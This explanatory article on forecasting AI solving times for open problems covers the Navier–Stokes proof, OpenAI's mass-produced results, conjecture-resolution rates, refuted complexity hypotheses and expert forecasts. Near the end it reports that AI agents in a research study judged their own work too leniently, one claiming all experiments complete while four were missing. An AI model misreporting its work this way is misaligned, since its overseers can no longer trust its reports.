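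AI agents answered the Navier–Stokes question in 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents running on an unreleased model proved on 5 September 2026 that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had started four days earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It set agents to work on all the open prize problems and some easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, separate groups tried to prove and to disprove that solutions stay smooth.

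One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also replaced their model with a further-trained version and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

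Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic; OpenAI denies having seen that work (Live Science, September 2026, "Why would you ruin your career?"). On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a singularity can form with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026).

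### What a forecaster would have known on 1 September

Ten thousand agents working on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. This is probably a little high, because some agents joined late. The Euler problem took about 5,000 agent-hours. A forecast for Navier–Stokes based on that figure, assuming that 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as 100, would have been half an hour. That is too low by a factor of 176, even though the two problems are closely related and OpenAI worked on both in the same week.

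Several inputs to a forecast were available. Lean could verify proofs, and OpenAI chose the number of agents and could measure how fast they wrote. But nobody knew which answer was right or how long its proof would be, and no computable limit on proof length holds for all theorems. Most importantly, nobody knew how likely an agent was to find the key idea in an hour of work.

If N agents search independently and each has a constant chance λ of success per hour, the average wait is 1/(Nλ). With 10,000 agents, the average wait is 100 hours if λ is one in a million, and 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, if λ is one in a billion. Nothing known on 1 September distinguished these two cases.

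The success gives only a rough estimate of λ. If the chance of success stays constant, 90% of waits last between 0.051 and 3.0 times the average, so a wait of 88 hours is consistent with any average from 29 hours to 71 days. The assumptions also failed here, because the agents shared ideas and OpenAI changed both the model and the prompts during the run.

The unsuccessful work on the other prize problems is even harder to use. OpenAI moved those agents elsewhere before they had finished, so we know only that the problems needed more time than they got. Statisticians call such times censored. One of those problems was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge proved it on 20 November with internal Claude models.

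### Three hours per result

OpenAI's next release covered far more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. The model fully solved about 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

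The three-hour figure leaves out the 3,628 failures, so it does not estimate how long an open problem takes. If every problem had the same constant chance of success per hour, the best estimate of the average solving time would be the total hours spent on all problems divided by the number of successes. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the time the model spent on each failure, assuming successes took three hours on average.

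| Time spent on each failure | Total time | Estimated average solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 12,000 hours | 32 hours |
| 6 hours | 22,884 hours | 62 hours |
| 30 hours | 109,956 hours | 296 hours |

The average time of successful attempts may mostly reflect the time limit. Suppose the model stops after six hours and its chance of success per hour is low. Successes are then spread almost evenly over the six hours and take about three hours on average, whether the true average solving time is 60 hours or 6,000.

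Earlier announcements had the same gap. In August OpenAI published ten results that had cost less than $2,000 each, and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% for the 4,000 problems. We can't apply such a rate to a new problem without knowing how OpenAI chose the old ones.

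### From a half-life of 117 years to eleven months

A forecaster can also ignore the details of a problem and ask how long similar problems have stayed open. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) did this for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share still open after each number of years and accounts for conjectures not yet resolved. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the data closely, which implies a constant chance of resolution of about 0.6% a year.

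AI Impacts warned that biases probably distort the result. For instance, a conjecture proved within months may never become famous enough for Wikipedia.

The recent figures come from djbinder, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. With a half-life of 117 years, the expected number for six months is

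100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/117)) ≈ 0.3

so the actual number was about a hundred times as high. Could this be luck? Even if the true rate had been the record of four a year, the chance of 32 or more independent resolutions in six months would be about one in 4 × 10²⁶. Resolutions aren't fully independent, since one new technique can settle several problems, but this can't plausibly explain so large a difference. The rate changed.

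The old estimate was reasonable. It implies that about 18 of 100 problems would be resolved over the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's finding that fewer than 32 were. It failed because it described problems that human mathematicians were working on, and AI systems then began working on them.

Solving 32 of 100 problems in six months corresponds to a half-life of about 11 months. It would be unwise to use this as the new constant, because AI systems are still improving, which would shorten it, and the easier problems may be solved first, which would lengthen it. Tao (2026) warned in September that good open problems could become scarce. Anyone can invent more questions, such as asking for a very distant digit of pi, but most are too easy, hopelessly hard or uninformative. The problems left on a list will therefore differ from those AI systems have already solved,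 and the past rate may not apply to them.

The change was also difficult to measure while it was happening. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, concluded that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but that the acceleration was hard to benchmark. The dates in a public list of problems can also be misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier, and the website changed their status only after somebody found or checked the solution.

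### Running times that seemed impossible to beat

Theoretical computer scientists had made a different kind of prediction, about how fast any method could ever be. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had sped these methods up only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Researchers therefore hypothesised that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and used these hypotheses to infer that many other problems were hard too.

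*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures by lowering the running-time exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

The central step is a faster way to multiply two thin tables of numbers. One has N rows and D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns, so their product has N² entries. Suppose a user wants only N²/√D of those entries:

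1. Calculating each wanted entry by itself takes about D operations, or N²√D in total.
2. Calculating the whole product takes slightly more than N² operations with an algorithm that Coppersmith published in 1982.
3. The new method goes through Coppersmith's algorithm and leaves out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. It takes about N²/D^0.063 operations.

For D = 1,024, and ignoring constant factors, these are 32N², slightly more than N², and 0.65N². The theorem with this exponent requires N to be at least D¹⁸, about 10⁵⁴ here. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into problems of this kind, as evidence that such problems were hard. The same conversions now extend the new method's savings to 3SUM and APSP.

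The evidence for the two hypotheses had consisted largely of failed attempts to disprove them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas, without success. Researchers had also proved that certain restricted methods can't do better. For example, APSP needs n³ operations if a program may only add numbers and take minimums. These proofs remain correct, but they don't apply to the new algorithm, because it uses ordinary multiplication.

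After Claude found a fast method, simpler ones followed within weeks. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives one for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain. The paper also refutes a similar hypothesis about finding five, seven or any larger odd number of values that add up to zero. One of the method's main ingredients had appeared in a 2010 paper on a different application. Specialists had therefore overlooked a short solution built partly from published work. A forecaster who knew the solution's length would still not have known when anyone would find it.

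The error in the hypotheses makes little difference to predictions of time in seconds. Ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, and the saving reaches half only at about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. A new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, also brings only a tiny improvement. Its time grows as n(log n)^0.9999999999999 instead of n log n, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice soon. But researchers had treated the exponents 2 and 3 as limits on every possible method, so even a slightly lower exponent disproves the hypotheses. A third major hypothesis, that no method can solve logic puzzles with n variables in substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, still stands.

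### Forecasts by experts

People had also tried to predict AI progress in mathematics by judgement and by extending trends. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares such forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after the survey, rather than the forecast 30 years or so.

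Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, so that miss alone would be weak evidence. But Todd also predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. It was already 40% a year earlier, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Todd attributes such errors partly to expecting progress at a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one since, when the faster one continued.

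Extending a trend worked better for METR's time horizons. Most forecasters expected the horizon for 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right in October. A horizon can be measured every few months, which gives forecasters a curve to extend, whereas the only public measurement of an open problem before it is solved is that it remains unsolved.

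Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule would have been to expect what they predicted for six months to take six to 18. Todd worked out this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new forecasts. Even if it passes, it will help predict when general advances will happen, such as AI solving its first prize problem, but not how long AI will take to solve any particular problem.

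Experts were also unreliable at predicting which result would come first. One paper in OpenAI's October release rules out zeros of the zeta function (the function in the Riemann hypothesis) from a quarter of the region where they could lie. It came out about six weeks before the proof of the full hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving the partial result without proving the full hypothesis.

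### Longer runs on open research questions

If more time reliably produced better work, one could at least predict progress on an unsolved problem from the time spent on it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this relationship outside pure mathematics. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit and up to five chances to resume work.

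None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. The agents spent 1,943 hours on them, or about 14 hours per submission. Lee and colleagues then compared each submission's running time with the share of conditions it met.

When different agents attempted the same problem, longer runs tended to score worse. The association between run length and score was −0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the longer run always scores higher. Without ties, the longer run would have scored higher in about 34% of comparisons. But this mainly reflects which agents were slow. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the weakest agents, had a median run of 19.5 hours, while the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol had a median of 2.9 hours.

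Comparing runs by the same agent avoids that difficulty, and the association between running time and score was then −0.06, with a 95% range of −0.26 to 0.14. This gives no evidence that longer runs are better, and only weak evidence that they aren't. Each agent submitted only once per problem, so these comparisons are between different problems. If harder problems take longer and get lower scores, that could hide a real benefit from extra time. The paper's discussion of running times also mixes results for 135 submissions with results for 105. A better test would be to give the same agent the same problem several times, with time limits chosen at random.

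The agents also decided when they had finished. In 58 of 64 runs that Lee and colleagues examined closely, the agent checked its own work too leniently. One agent's checking program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although its list omitted four planned experiments. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step even if the agent considers it finished, so these results don't show that extra time is wasted on mathematical problems with a strict verifier.

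### A record that could test a forecast

Testing any theory of solving time on open problems requires a record of attempts that doesn't depend on how they turned out. The list of problems has to be fixed in advance, and researchers should pick from it at random, since people otherwise choose problems that look promising. For every attempt, successful or not, the record needs:

- the model, the number of agents and how they shared their work;
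- the tokens, clock time and money spent;
- any hints or partial results that the agents received;
- the reason why the attempt stopped.

With such data, the Kaplan–Meier method could estimate what share of problems remain unsolved after a given number of agent-hours, including problems the agents gave up on. That estimate could then be compared with forecasts made beforehand.

Parts of this already exist. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is a dated list that keeps its original ranking when problems are solved, although AI models ranked the problems by importance, not difficulty. Left to Solve, a website where people assign their own AI agents to open problems, lists 57,410 problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. Its "Graveyard" lists unsuccessful attempts and why they failed. TheoremDB keeps permanent records of both proofs and attempts. But users of such sites can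 choose which problems to work on, and failed attempts are not recorded unless someone submits them.

OpenAI is better placed to run a test, because it knows what happened on all 4,000 of its problems. It has so far published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten, all of them successes. It could give the same model the 3,628 failures again, with the same time limit and no new hints. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of success, this second round would produce about 337 successes. If the model can't solve most of the remaining problems, it would produce very few.
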